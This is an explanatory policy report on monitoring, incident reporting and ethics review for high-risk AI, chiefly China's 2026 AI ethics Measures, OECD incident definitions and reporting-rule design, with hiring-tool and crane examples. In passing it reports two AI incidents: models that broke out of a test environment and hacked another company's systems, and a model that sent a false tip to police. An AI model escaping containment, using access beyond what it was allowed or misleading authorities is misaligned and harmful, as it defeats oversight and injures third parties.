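# Monitoring, incident reporting and ethics review duties for providers of high-risk AI

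## What monitoring, reporting and ethics review require, and of whom

A high-risk AI system is one that is subject to stricter legal duties because of what people use it for, such as hiring, lending or medical care. Some of those duties end by the time the system goes on sale. Others arise only after the system has hurt somebody and a court has to decide who pays. In-process duties fall between these two and apply to a company while it is developing, running or changing the system.

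The three main duties are monitoring, reporting and technology-ethics review. Monitoring means collecting data on how a system behaves and searching the data for signs of trouble. Reporting means telling somebody outside the company, usually a regulator, when something has gone wrong. Technology-ethics review is a Chinese requirement. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) requires tech companies, universities and other organisations that create AI algorithms, models or systems to set up an ethics committee or outsource the work. The final version, still labelled a trial, came out in April 2026. A committee must also carry out follow-up reviews of projects it has approved.

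### Before release, during use, after harm

Chinese regulation has general terms for the three stages at which law can act: before the event (事前), while it is under way (事中) and afterwards (事后). In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guiding opinions to every ministry and province, *国务院关于加强和规范事中事后监管的指导意见*, which ordered a shift of administrative resources from prior approval (事前审批) to "in-process and ex-post regulation" (事中事后监管). A ministry that had abolished an approval still had to supervise the activity if it needed supervision. Where officials could not yet judge a new technology, they were to set an "observation period" (观察期) and deal with problems as they came up. The opinions also called for compulsory reporting of product-quality accidents.

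The Chinese phrase combines the second and third moments. Separating them is useful for AI because monitoring a running system and paying damages for a past failure are very different burdens.

Approval before release can stop a bad system before anybody suffers, but it covers only one version of the system, assessed under test conditions on one date. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) look for failures that the testers thought of in advance. After release, the system also faces attackers and users with other purposes, and it behaves in ways nobody expected. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, go further and invoke normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable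 over time in sufficiently complex systems, though the case for in-process duties does not depend on this claim.

Some failures are too small to detect in a pre-release trial. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50% of men and 47% of equally qualified women. A trial with 500 applicants of each sex would usually miss the gap, because chance alone often produces a three-point difference in a sample of that size. With 10,000 of each, an ordinary statistical test would almost always find it. A widely used tool soon processes that many applicants, which a pre-release trial may never do.

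Updates cause a different problem because they can change a system after it has passed its test. A group of Chinese scholars tried to address this in their 2024 draft of an AI law, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated into English. Article 42 of the draft requires a security risk assessment before a product goes to users and a new one after any "significant changes". For "critical AI", the draft's category for systems with stricter duties, Article 54 adds an assessment at least once a year. Article 42 does not define a significant change, so a company may be able to avoid a new assessment by classifying an update as minor.

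### Developer, provider and deployer

Suppose one company trains a large language model. A second company uses the model to build a hiring tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and sells the tool under its own name. An employer buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview.

The model company is a developer, which means it builds a model or system. The tool company is the provider of the hiring tool. Under EU law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In Chinese drafts, a provider is whoever offers the product or service. The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The term in Chinese drafts is "user".

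These labels overlap. EU law has no separate role for developers, so the model company also counts as a provider there, but of a model rather than a hiring tool. Chinese drafts and US state laws do have a separate developer role, and the tool company can be both developer and provider because it has built a system. The scholars' draft also has an article on employers, who must tell workers how they use AI and may not punish or dismiss anyone based on AI alone. It does not mention hiring.

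Suppose the model company releases a new version of its model that happens to give lower marks to CVs with a gap of a year or two, which affects mothers most. The model company knows exactly what it changed and when, and could find the shift by running the old and new versions on the same CVs, but it has no particular reason to test CVs and seldom learns who got an interview. The tool company holds the scores from all its customers, so it could notice that women's rankings fell everywhere in the same week, but it could not say why because it did not retrain the model. Only the employer can see whether its recruiters still read the CVs or just follow the ranking. It also knows whom it interviewed and who complained, but thirty vacancies a year are too few for it to find a statistical pattern, and a rejected applicant knows only the result of their own application.

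Sidhu and colleagues state that no single actor can see every sign of harm. Automated monitoring cannot fill the gap. They cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share that monitors miss could well be higher for harms spread thinly over strangers, because engineers running a cloud service are actively looking for faults.

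Older industries have dealt with the same problem by collecting reports from many sources. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States, which estimated that 91% of them reached the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% already received from other sources. AI incidents are probably harder to detect, since a bird strike tends to leave a mark while an applicant sees no sign of a biased ranking. Even so, the comparison suggests that a law requiring only one role to report will miss many incidents.

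### Incident, hazard and near miss

Before anybody can report an incident, someone has to say what one is. The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. They list four kinds:

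- harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms. A near miss, which could have caused harm but did not, therefore counts as a hazard. The OECD's most severe categories are the serious incident, which involves death or serious harm of the other kinds, and the disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

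The hiring example is an incident because the mothers who lost interviews suffered the third kind of harm. If the tool company had caught the fault in a check an hour before the new version went live, it would have been a near miss. The definitions also cover misuse and harm done during development. Small incidents can add up to a serious one, which matters for a tool that does each applicant only a modest wrong. The word "plausibly" makes the definition of a hazard too broad. Almost any defect in a hiring tool could plausibly lead to discrimination, so a company that took the definition literally would have to report almost every defect.

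Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and so does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The EU's AI Act instead attaches its reporting duty to the "serious incident", which requires that harm has occurred. Because these definitions differ, two counts of "AI incidents" may measure different things.

Classifying an incident takes judgement even when the definition is settled. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from the news and labels them by machine. One of its entries, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, concerns a 2026 test in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The monitor labelled the case an incident on the ground that it disrupted critical infrastructure, yet the same entry lists the types of harm as economic and reputational. A legal duty to report could depend on whether an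 AI company's servers count as critical infrastructure.

The OECD has also drawn up a common form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. It kept 29, ten because they appeared in at least three of the schemes and 19 because they filled gaps. These are grouped under eight headings, from the details of the harm to the data, the model and the task. Only seven criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the event, the identity of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are optional, which suits a form open to any member of the public but would be odd in one for a company reporting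 on its own product. The framework is meant to complement national schemes, and it does not oblige anyone to report or set a deadline.

### The five parts of a reporting rule

A legal duty to report needs to specify what triggers a report, when it is due, who receives it, what it must contain, and what happens after it is submitted.

The trigger is the event that activates the duty. Some governments route AI incidents through a channel built for another purpose, such as reporting data breaches, service outages or suspicious payments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the borrowed channel keeps its old trigger. The hiring tool in the example leaked no data, never went offline and moved no money, so it could disadvantage thousands of applicants without activating any of those duties. A government can adapt the trigger, as Israel's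 anti-money-laundering authority did when it told reporting bodies to file if generative AI or deepfakes gave rise to suspicion. South Korea's guidance for the financial sector has a much lower threshold, requiring only a concern that an incident may occur.

Reporting deadlines range from a fixed number of hours or days to words like "promptly". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that, of the twenty, only the EU and its member states tie a defined level of severity to a deadline. The date a deadline runs from matters as much as its length. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a model made by Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The company would probably have met a fifteen-day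 deadline that ran from detection, but would have missed one that ran from the event by about two months.

Reports often go to a national regulator. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to a market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. Article 55 of the scholars' draft would also require developers and providers of critical AI to disclose security risks to users. For the hiring tool, the users are the employers, who could stop using the ranking the same afternoon, while a regulator would need longer to act.

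The main choice about an incident report's content is how much explanation to require at the start. The European Commission's draft form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. The OECD's form includes categories such as human error and overreliance from the outset. Both forms are useful only if the evidence still exists, so a reporting duty depends on an earlier duty to keep logs. The Commission's form also has a field for the date an incident ended, but does not specify whether that means the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

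Wei and Heim distinguish four possible responses to a report: sharing the information with others in the industry, publishing it, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. A rule may provide for none of these, in which case the report is only kept on file.

### Early warning, learning and accountability

How a legislature should fill in the five parts depends on what it wants the reports to achieve. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page, in introducing draft guidance on serious incidents, lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts more weight on continuous learning, narrowing the gap between what industry and government know, and coordinating efforts to limit harm. These aims are all reasonable, but it is difficult to achieve them all with one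 report.

If the tool company notices one morning that women's rankings have dropped, early warning requires a two-line message to every employer before lunch, even if the cause is unknown. For learning, the company should spend some weeks comparing versions of the model, then write up the cause and any earlier near misses involving the same fault. For accountability, it needs a record of who knew what, and when. If the company expects that record to reach a court, its lawyers will want to review the message before it goes out, and the write-up will probably be shorter.

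Hoefer sees the same tension in the recent American rules, where candour makes a report useful for prevention but also useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries, say that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. A voluntary scheme will not work if the people who report to it expect a fine. Some schemes offer reporters confidentiality or anonymity, which helps learning but leaves a regulator with nobody to hold responsible.

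The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, makes the related argument that people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably and so risk building mechanisms too broad for anyone to act on. Its members have an interest in keeping the compulsory part narrow, since they are among the companies that would have to file the reports, but the distinction between the three terms is still valid.

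Wei and Heim suggest that a government with several goals may need several systems, such as a voluntary one for industry staff, modelled on the FAA's, and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, with separate channels for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. But separate systems can scatter reports of one failure across several offices, and somebody then has to work out that the employer's complaint, the tool company's chart and the model company's release note all concern the same week.

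## How a Chinese ethics committee approves an AI project

In China, the leader of an AI project must apply to an ethics committee for technology-ethics review and get its approval before the project starts. The committee is normally inside the same company or university. The rules are in a 2022 policy paper, general Measures from 2023 and AI Measures from 2026. The AI Measures leave much of the procedure to the general Measures.

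### From the 2022 Opinions to the AI Measures

In 2022, the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy paper, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. It made universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies responsible for the ethics of their own research, and named AI, life sciences and medicine as fields that need ethics committees. It also called for a list of high-risk activities, for which outside experts would check the committee's conclusion.

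The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other departments, set out an ethics review procedure for every field of science. They are dated 7 September 2023, became public on 8 October and took effect on 1 December.

MIIT and ten other bodies published the draft AI rules on 7 August 2025. The Chinese text of the final AI Measures gives 20 March 2026 as the date of issue, as does Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) gives 2 April, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives 3 April. These later dates refer to the announcement, which Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*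 (2026) reported on 3 April. Article 37 puts the AI Measures into force on the day of issue, so they applied for about two weeks before most companies could have known about them.

Ten departments issued the final text. The Ministry of Education had joined, while the culture ministry and the financial regulator had dropped out. The title changed from "management services" to "review and services". More importantly, privacy became a separate review criterion, and applicants now have to submit measures for monitoring risks. But they no longer have to assess the risks of misuse and abuse, as MIIT's draft had required, and only have to describe the technology's expected application. A company with a voice-cloning tool could therefore describe its use for dubbing and audiobooks without mentioning that it could be used for fraud.

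### Which projects need review, and who reviews them

The AI Measures cover AI research, technology development and similar activities in mainland China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Software that forecasts demand for spare parts probably needs no review. Discrimination is not on the list, so the hiring tool from the earlier example would have to be covered as a risk to human dignity, even though committees examine fairness during a review.

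The company makes the first decision about whether a project is within scope. Under the 2023 Measures (reproduced in English by AGORA, an archive of AI laws), the committee writes its organisation's method for assessing risk. The project leader has to apply for review only if the assessment puts the project within scope.

Under Article 9 of the AI Measures, organisations are to set up an ethics committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which makes a committee compulsory only if the organisation's research touches ethically sensitive areas, a term the 2023 Measures do not define. Geopolitechs reads the AI Measures as requiring a committee at every organisation that develops AI, but the wording is less clear than that. The draft required committees only from organisations with "the necessary prerequisites", and the final text removed this limit. Some companies have set up their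 own committees, including the social platform Soul App in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026).

A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include specialists in the relevant technology, in ethics and in law, people of different genders, and people from other organisations. The AI Measures add that the specialists must cover both AI technology and its applications. At least five members must attend a meeting, a quorum that SESEC wrongly gives as the size of the committee. The AI Measures have no voting rule, so the 2023 Measures apply, which require the votes of two-thirds of the members present, or four votes if five attend.

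Organisations that have no ethics committee, or whose committee cannot adequately review the project, must commission an outside service centre, as must individual researchers with no employer. Provincial authorities and ministries can set up these centres within existing institutions, and the centres must have full-time staff with the skills to review AI. Under the 2023 Measures, these applicants went to another organisation's committee instead.

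### The application and the six criteria

An application has three parts. The first is a project plan covering the purpose, staff and funding, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, and the expected product and its intended users. The second is a risk assessment, with measures for monitoring and early warning and plans for controlling risks and handling emergencies. The third is a written commitment to research ethics and integrity.

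The second part requires a company to decide in advance how it will detect problems. For the hiring tool, the company might plan to compare men's and women's scores every week and alert a named person if they diverge.

The committee or centre then chooses a procedure. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or the application concerns a small change to an approved project, two members can handle it. A negative opinion, a doubt or a disagreement between them sends the case to a full meeting. Reviewers concentrate on six criteria:

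- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the team has taken steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), a term that Geopolitechs connects with delivery and ride-hailing platforms.
- **Controllability and trustworthiness:** whether the system can withstand extreme conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether there are plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.
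- **Transparency and explainability:** whether the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks, and uses effective techniques to make it easier to explain.
- **Accountability:** whether logs make each stage traceable, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether there is enough protection for personal data, from collection to use.

None of these has a pass mark. The committee has to ask what the company did about bias, but no article sets a limit for judging whether the hiring tool's three-point gap between men and women is too wide. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made the same complaint about technology ethics in general, arguing that ethical positions are hard to put into practice because they have principles but no concrete standards of measurement. Science and Technology Daily reported her remarks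 from the November 2026 founding meeting of a national society for technology ethics, which the 2022 Opinions had called for.

MIIT has started work on such standards. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes a trial in selected cities from 1 June to 30 November 2026, meant to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the reasons for the pilot. Standards on how to assess risk would help committees reach similar decisions on similar projects, but they might not settle how much bias is acceptable.

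### The decision and the appeal

The committee or centre has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, reject it or require changes. It can extend the deadline in complex cases if it specifies by how much. Geopolitechs translates the third outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese (修改后再审) means that the reviewers examine the project again after the applicant has changed it, so the applicant cannot make the changes and begin without another review. The 2023 Measures list approval with modifications as a separate outcome, but the AI Measures do not.

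An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the body that made it. If that body finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days. There is no appeal to a higher body, and no procedure for anyone else to appeal against an approval. After approving a project, the committee must carry out follow-up reviews and can suspend the project.

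### Expert re-examination

Some projects need a second review, organised by government, before the committee can approve them. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in a commentary on the 2023 Measures, describe this expert re-examination as a new model for projects with larger ethical risks. The 2023 list had seven entries, four of them biomedical. The AI Measures keep the other three almost word for word, and all three concern the development of systems:

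- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

A widely used chatbot could easily fall under the second entry, and a self-driving system under the third. The hiring tool falls under none of them, however many applicants it ranks. The AI Measures do not define "human–machine integration" (人机融合), which could mean only devices such as implants or could also cover a companion app that people come to depend on. SESEC points out that the entries trigger an extra procedure and are not a formal risk classification like the one in the EU's AI Act.

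The organisation applies for re-examination after its committee or service centre has given preliminary approval. State-owned enterprises under the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant ministry. All other organisations apply to the provincial authority. The ministry or province assembles a panel of at least five experts, including specialists in ethics and law. Members of the original committee may not take part. The panel reviews the committee's opinion more than the project itself, checking whether the opinion is reasonable and complies with the rules. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the whole panel, not just two-thirds of those present.

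The authority must reply within 30 days of receiving the request, and the committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The first review can also take 30 days, so a listed project can wait about two months, not counting extensions or the time needed to prepare the second application.

Article 26 exempts many projects from this second stage. If the state already requires registration, filing or a licence for an AI activity, and that process includes ethics compliance, the organisation may skip expert re-examination. The article names deep synthesis (the generation or alteration of media by AI), recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. According to MIIT's explanation of the AI Measures, the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

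This exemption is reasonable if the other regulator examines the same questions. But the 2023 Measures gave only administrative approval as an example of a process that could replace re-examination, whereas Article 26 also accepts registration and filing, which can be much less demanding. Article 26 probably exempts many projects under the second entry from re-examination, because chatbots and recommendation feeds are typical of the services these other rules cover. The committee must still review these projects itself.

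In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, the whole review should normally take no more than 72 hours. For a listed project, the committee should finish its part within 36 hours. The 2023 Measures count the expert panel's re-examination towards the 72 hours, which leaves the panel about 36 hours. They also forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

### Whether a company's own committee can be independent

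The company whose project is under review chooses the committee's members and pays for its staff and offices. If the committee rejects a product the company has spent a year developing, the members who work for the company will have to explain the decision to colleagues, and perhaps to their managers. Article 9 requires "effective measures" to guarantee independence but does not specify any.

Under the 2023 Measures, members with a conflict of interest must withdraw, and the authorities can penalise members for favouritism and companies for interfering with a review. Anyone may file a complaint. Geopolitechs describes the review system as placing ethics governance inside organisations while the state keeps ultimate supervisory authority. That arrangement has some merit, because insiders know the AI system and can ask for data that an outsider would not know existed.

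The rule on outside members sets no minimum number, so a company could appoint one or two. Read literally, the AI Measures also allow a valid vote with no outsider present. Under the 2023 Measures, the members at a meeting must come from the different categories in the rule on composition, which include people from other organisations. Article 14 of the AI Measures refers instead to the categories in Article 10, which names only professional backgrounds: AI technology, applications, ethics and law. But Article 10 also incorporates the older rule on composition, so a careful committee might still insist on having an outsider present.

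A service centre is more independent, but the company still commissions it, and a centre that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The final text, unlike the draft, bars a centre from doing both the first review and the re-examination of the same project. Expert re-examination is the strongest protection because a public authority chooses the panel. But under the 2023 Measures the committee decides whether a project is on the list, so a committee that defers to the company could keep a project from reaching the panel.

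An independent committee is also of little use if it lacks competence. 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, quotes Liu Junrong, who heads a research institute at Guangzhou Medical University, as saying that the ability of ethics committees varies widely between institutions. Liu says a committee that lacks expertise in a new technology should at least bring in an independent consultant. The AI Measures allow committees to do this but do not require it. Consultants must have no direct interest in the project, and they cannot vote.

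The only compulsory check on the hiring tool before launch could therefore be a vote by five employees of the company that wants to sell it.

### Whether an organisation that only uses AI needs approval

The AI Measures apply to "scientific research, technology development and other activities" (科学研究、技术开发等活动). An employer that buys the hiring tool doesn't train a model or write code, so whether the Measures apply to it depends on how broadly "other activities" is interpreted.

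A national expert committee's 2021 ethics norms for AI suggest that the AI Measures do not cover employers that only buy AI tools. The norms divide work on AI into management, research and development, supply, and use, and they define use as buying, consuming and operating AI products and services. If the AI Measures follow the same division, buying a tool is not research and development. The application form supports this reading, since applicants must explain how the algorithm works and where the data came from, which an employer could seldom do.

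Chongqing's science and technology bureau took the opposite view in guidance from December 2024, which lists the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need ethics review. Taken literally, the guidance would require an employer in Chongqing to get a review before buying the tool. It predates the AI Measures and applies only in that city, but Article 34 lets provincial authorities write their own detailed rules, so whether an employer needs a review may continue to depend on where it is.

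The national text is probably best read as covering organisations that change an AI system, but not those that only use one. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and runs it as delivered would not need approval under the AI Measures. If it retrained the tool on its own scans, that would be technology development and the AI Measures would apply. If it tested the tool on patients as a study, the 2023 Measures would apply because they cover research on people. The employer in the hiring example does neither, so in most of China no ethics committee would ask how its recruiters use the ranking.

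## China's follow-up review after approval

A Chinese ethics committee that approves an AI project has to keep reviewing it. Under Article 17 of the AI Measures, these follow-up reviews (跟踪审查) should generally be no more than 12 months apart. Article 25 shortens the interval to six months for projects on the official list for expert re-examination. Between reviews, the project leader must look for changes in ethical risk and report them promptly to the committee. If an outside service centre approved the project, the centre takes the committee's place.

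The 2023 Measures had already set these intervals for every field of science, and the draft AI rules also contained them, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. A company developing a chatbot that can sway public opinion therefore has the same six-month review interval as a laboratory putting human stem cells into animal embryos, although the chatbot will probably change far more in that time.

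### What the committee reviews

The AI Measures take the content of a follow-up review from Article 19 of the 2023 Measures. In the English text on AGORA, it has four parts:

- how the team is carrying out the project plan, and any adjustments to it;
- whether the team has put its measures against ethical risks into practice;
- possible changes in ethical risk, and anything that may affect the rights or safety of research participants;
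- anything else that needs follow-up.

For the hiring tool, the committee could ask whether the company compared men's and women's scores every week, as promised, and what it found. It could also ask whether the tool still only ranks applicants or now rejects some automatically. The committee may require the project leader to submit documents. Neither set of Measures requires the committee to test the system or speak to the people the system affects, so a follow-up review can consist only of reading the team's own account.

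A follow-up review can use a simplified procedure, with only two committee members, if the project has had no major adjustments in the preceding period. The chair picks the members, and they must record why the simplified procedure applies. Any member can ask for a full meeting instead. The committee may also change how often it reviews a project under this procedure. This power and the word "generally" in the 12-month rule probably allow a very low-risk project to go more than a year without review.

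A committee can suspend or end a project "where necessary", but the Measures give no criteria for this. The committee approves and suspends an activity, such as developing the hiring tool, and no article covers recalling copies that employers have already bought. The Measures also have no rule on when follow-up review ends. A company could argue that its project finished on the day the tool went on sale, which is when the tool starts to affect large numbers of applicants. The better reading is that follow-up continues for as long as the company keeps updating the tool, since each update is further technology development. Even then, a tool that nobody updates may no longer be reviewed.

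### When a change forces a new review

Under Article 20 of the 2023 Measures, the project leader must report if a change to the plan or a change outside the project may have altered the ethical risks. An outside change could be a new law or an update to a model the company rents from a supplier. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, describes ethics review as the base layer of a wider set of rules that includes measures on human-like AI companions. The companion measures took effect on 15 July 2026, so a committee that had approved a companion app in April would have had good reason to review it again that summer.

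After a report, the committee weighs the risks and benefits and advises on whether the project should continue. For most projects, it carries out a new ethics review only if it thinks one is necessary. For a project on the official list, a significant change in risk requires a new review and a new expert re-examination. MIIT's explanation of the AI Measures repeats this requirement.

The 2023 Measures let two members handle a minor modification if it does not affect the ratio of risk to benefit. The AI Measures, in Geopolitechs' translation, require only that the modification not increase the ratio, so two members can now approve a small change that makes a system safer. But a modification that doubled both the risk and the benefit would also pass this test, because the ratio would stay the same, even though the people exposed to the risk may not be the ones who benefit. Excluding such cases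 depends on the word "minor", which neither text defines. "Significant" is also undefined, so it is initially up to the project leader to judge which changes matter.

### An example from April 2026 to March 2027

Suppose a company is developing software that moves cranes at a container port where dock workers walk. The software decides by itself when and where to move a load. It is on the official list because it is a highly autonomous decision system for a setting with safety risks. No other regulator's approval exempts it from expert re-examination.

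In the first version, a crane stops whenever its cameras detect a person, and waits for an operator to restart it. In September, the team installs a new model that slows the crane and steers the load around the person. The port can move more containers, but an operator no longer decides whether it is safe to continue. The timetable below assumes the committee and the province take all the time they normally have.

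| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | The committee accepts the application. |
| 1 May | The committee gives preliminary approval, and the company applies to the province for expert re-examination. |
| 31 May | The province sends back the panel's approval. |
| 1 June | The committee gives final approval. |
| 1 July | The 30 days for registering the project on the national platform end. |
| 14 September | The team installs the new model and reports the change. |
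| 16 September | The committee accepts an application for a new review. |
| 16 October | The committee gives preliminary approval to the new version. |
| 17 October | The company applies for a new expert re-examination. |
| 16 November | The province sends back the panel's approval. |
| 17 November | The committee gives final approval to the new version. |
| 1 December | The six-month follow-up review is due. |
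| 31 March 2027 | The deadline for the annual report on the project arrives. |

The second approval takes 64 days from the date of the change. The AI Measures don't automatically stop the cranes during that time, though the committee can suspend the project. The 2023 Measures treat work beyond the approved scope as a violation, and running cranes that no longer wait for an operator is probably outside that scope. The company would be safest restoring the old version until 17 November.

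The December review is still due because no article restarts the six-month period after a new approval. Since the project has had a major adjustment, a review by two members is not enough and the committee needs a full meeting.

If the project leader had treated the new model as a routine update, the committee might not have learned of it until 1 December, 11 weeks after the cranes began acting without waiting for an operator. If the team had installed it the day after a follow-up review, the delay could have been almost six months.

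### Registration and annual reports

An organisation must register its ethics committee on a national platform run by MOST within 30 days of setting it up, giving the committee's members, charter and working rules. It must also register each listed project within 30 days of approval, including its plan and the results of the ethics review and expert re-examination, and update the entry when these change. Before 31 March each year, it reports on the committee's work the previous year and the progress of its listed projects. Service centres also register and report annually.

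The crane company would therefore have to put its September change on the platform. The hiring company would not have to put changes to its tool there, because the tool is not on the list. It would register its committee, and the authorities might learn about a problem with the tool only if the committee chose to mention it in the annual report. A change in risk has to be reported only to the committee, which is usually inside the same company and has no general duty to pass the report on. Neither set of Measures requires the platform to publish what it receives, so employers using the tool would not learn of the problem that way.

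### Complaints and penalties

Article 31 of the AI Measures requires organisations, provinces and ministries to set up channels for reporting ethics violations. Under the 2023 Measures, people can complain to the organisation or to the authorities, and the organisation's committee must help investigate. Neither text guarantees anonymity or protects employees from retaliation. An engineer who knew that the crane team had hidden a change would take a considerable risk by reporting it to the company, and would probably do better to report it to the province.

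The organisation is mainly responsible for investigating violations by its own staff. If the organisation or one of its leaders is suspected of a violation, the authority above it investigates, or the province's science department does if there is no such authority.

The AI Measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other rules. The 2023 Measures list the main violations, which include forging review documents, starting a project without approval, going beyond the approved scope and obstructing a review. The list does not mention failing to report a change in risk, although its final item covers any other breach. Offenders may also have to pay damages or face prosecution under other laws.

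These borrowed penalties fit some failures much better than others. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases, but those fines are for mishandling personal data, and the crane company's failure was not reporting its new model. The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress fits better because it covers research that violates technology ethics. Authorities can order the organisation to correct the violation, take back public funding and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation and bar the organisation from publicly funded research for a time. A private company that takes no public money has less to lose from these penalties than a university does, unless the authorities treat the company's earnings from the altered system as illegal gains.

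### How companies and local authorities apply the rules

Very little is public about how these rules work in practice. Neither the ministries nor the companies appear to have published figures on follow-up reviews, reports of changed risk or suspended AI projects. This is partly because the AI Measures took effect on 20 March 2026, so the first six-month reviews under them could not fall due until September, and the first yearly ones not until March 2027. But the 2023 Measures have required follow-up reviews of AI projects within their scope since December 2023, and no results from those reviews appear to have been published either.

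The best evidence should come from MIIT's pilot programme, which ended on 30 November 2026. Xinhua reports that it ran in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones. According to SESEC, the plan called for at least three expert re-examinations, a system for risk reporting and early warning, and monthly MIIT checks on the progress of reviews. Cities then had to submit summary reports, and regions that did well were to receive publicity and preferential funding. These rewards give cities and regions a reason to report many completed reviews and few failures. No results appear to have been published by early December.

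Officials have described the work only in general terms. At a State Council press conference on 26 August, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, confirmed that several cities were trying out ethics review. He also promised monitoring of AI safety risks and a database of vulnerabilities in AI products. The press report of his remarks does not include the number of reviews.

Guidance for medicine is more specific. In August 2026, MOST published ethics guidelines for research on AI that reads medical images, drawn up by a subcommittee of the national ethics committee. Under the guidelines, Science and Technology Daily reported, researchers should check an algorithm on different equipment, in different hospitals and with different patient groups to guard against performance drift in clinical use. Wang Guoyu, a member of the subcommittee, called on developers to monitor their systems continuously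 and on ethics committees to get better at handling risks that change. Liu Junrong, the medical ethicist whom 张 interviewed, warned that review alone is not enough, because researchers may comply with an approved plan only on paper.

### Evidence from medical research

Geopolitechs compares China's continuing supervision of AI projects with the regulation of drugs and medical research, where ethics committees have reviewed ongoing studies for decades. The 2023 Measures' definition of minimal risk reflects this medical origin, using a health check-up as one of its points of comparison.

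The United States has long used this method, through hospital and university ethics committees known as institutional review boards. In 1998, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported, in *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform*, that the boards carried out minimal continuing review. They were overworked, relied heavily on what researchers sent them and seldom visited studies. Boards also received large numbers of reports about harm to patients in trials at other hospitals, often without the total number of patients. A board told of five cases of liver damage, for example, might not know whether they occurred among 50 patients, which would be alarming, or among 5,000, which might not be.

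*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American ethics review boards. The studies documented wide differences in how boards operate and what they decide, but contained little on how well boards protect participants. The case for yearly review therefore rests more on plausibility than on measured results.

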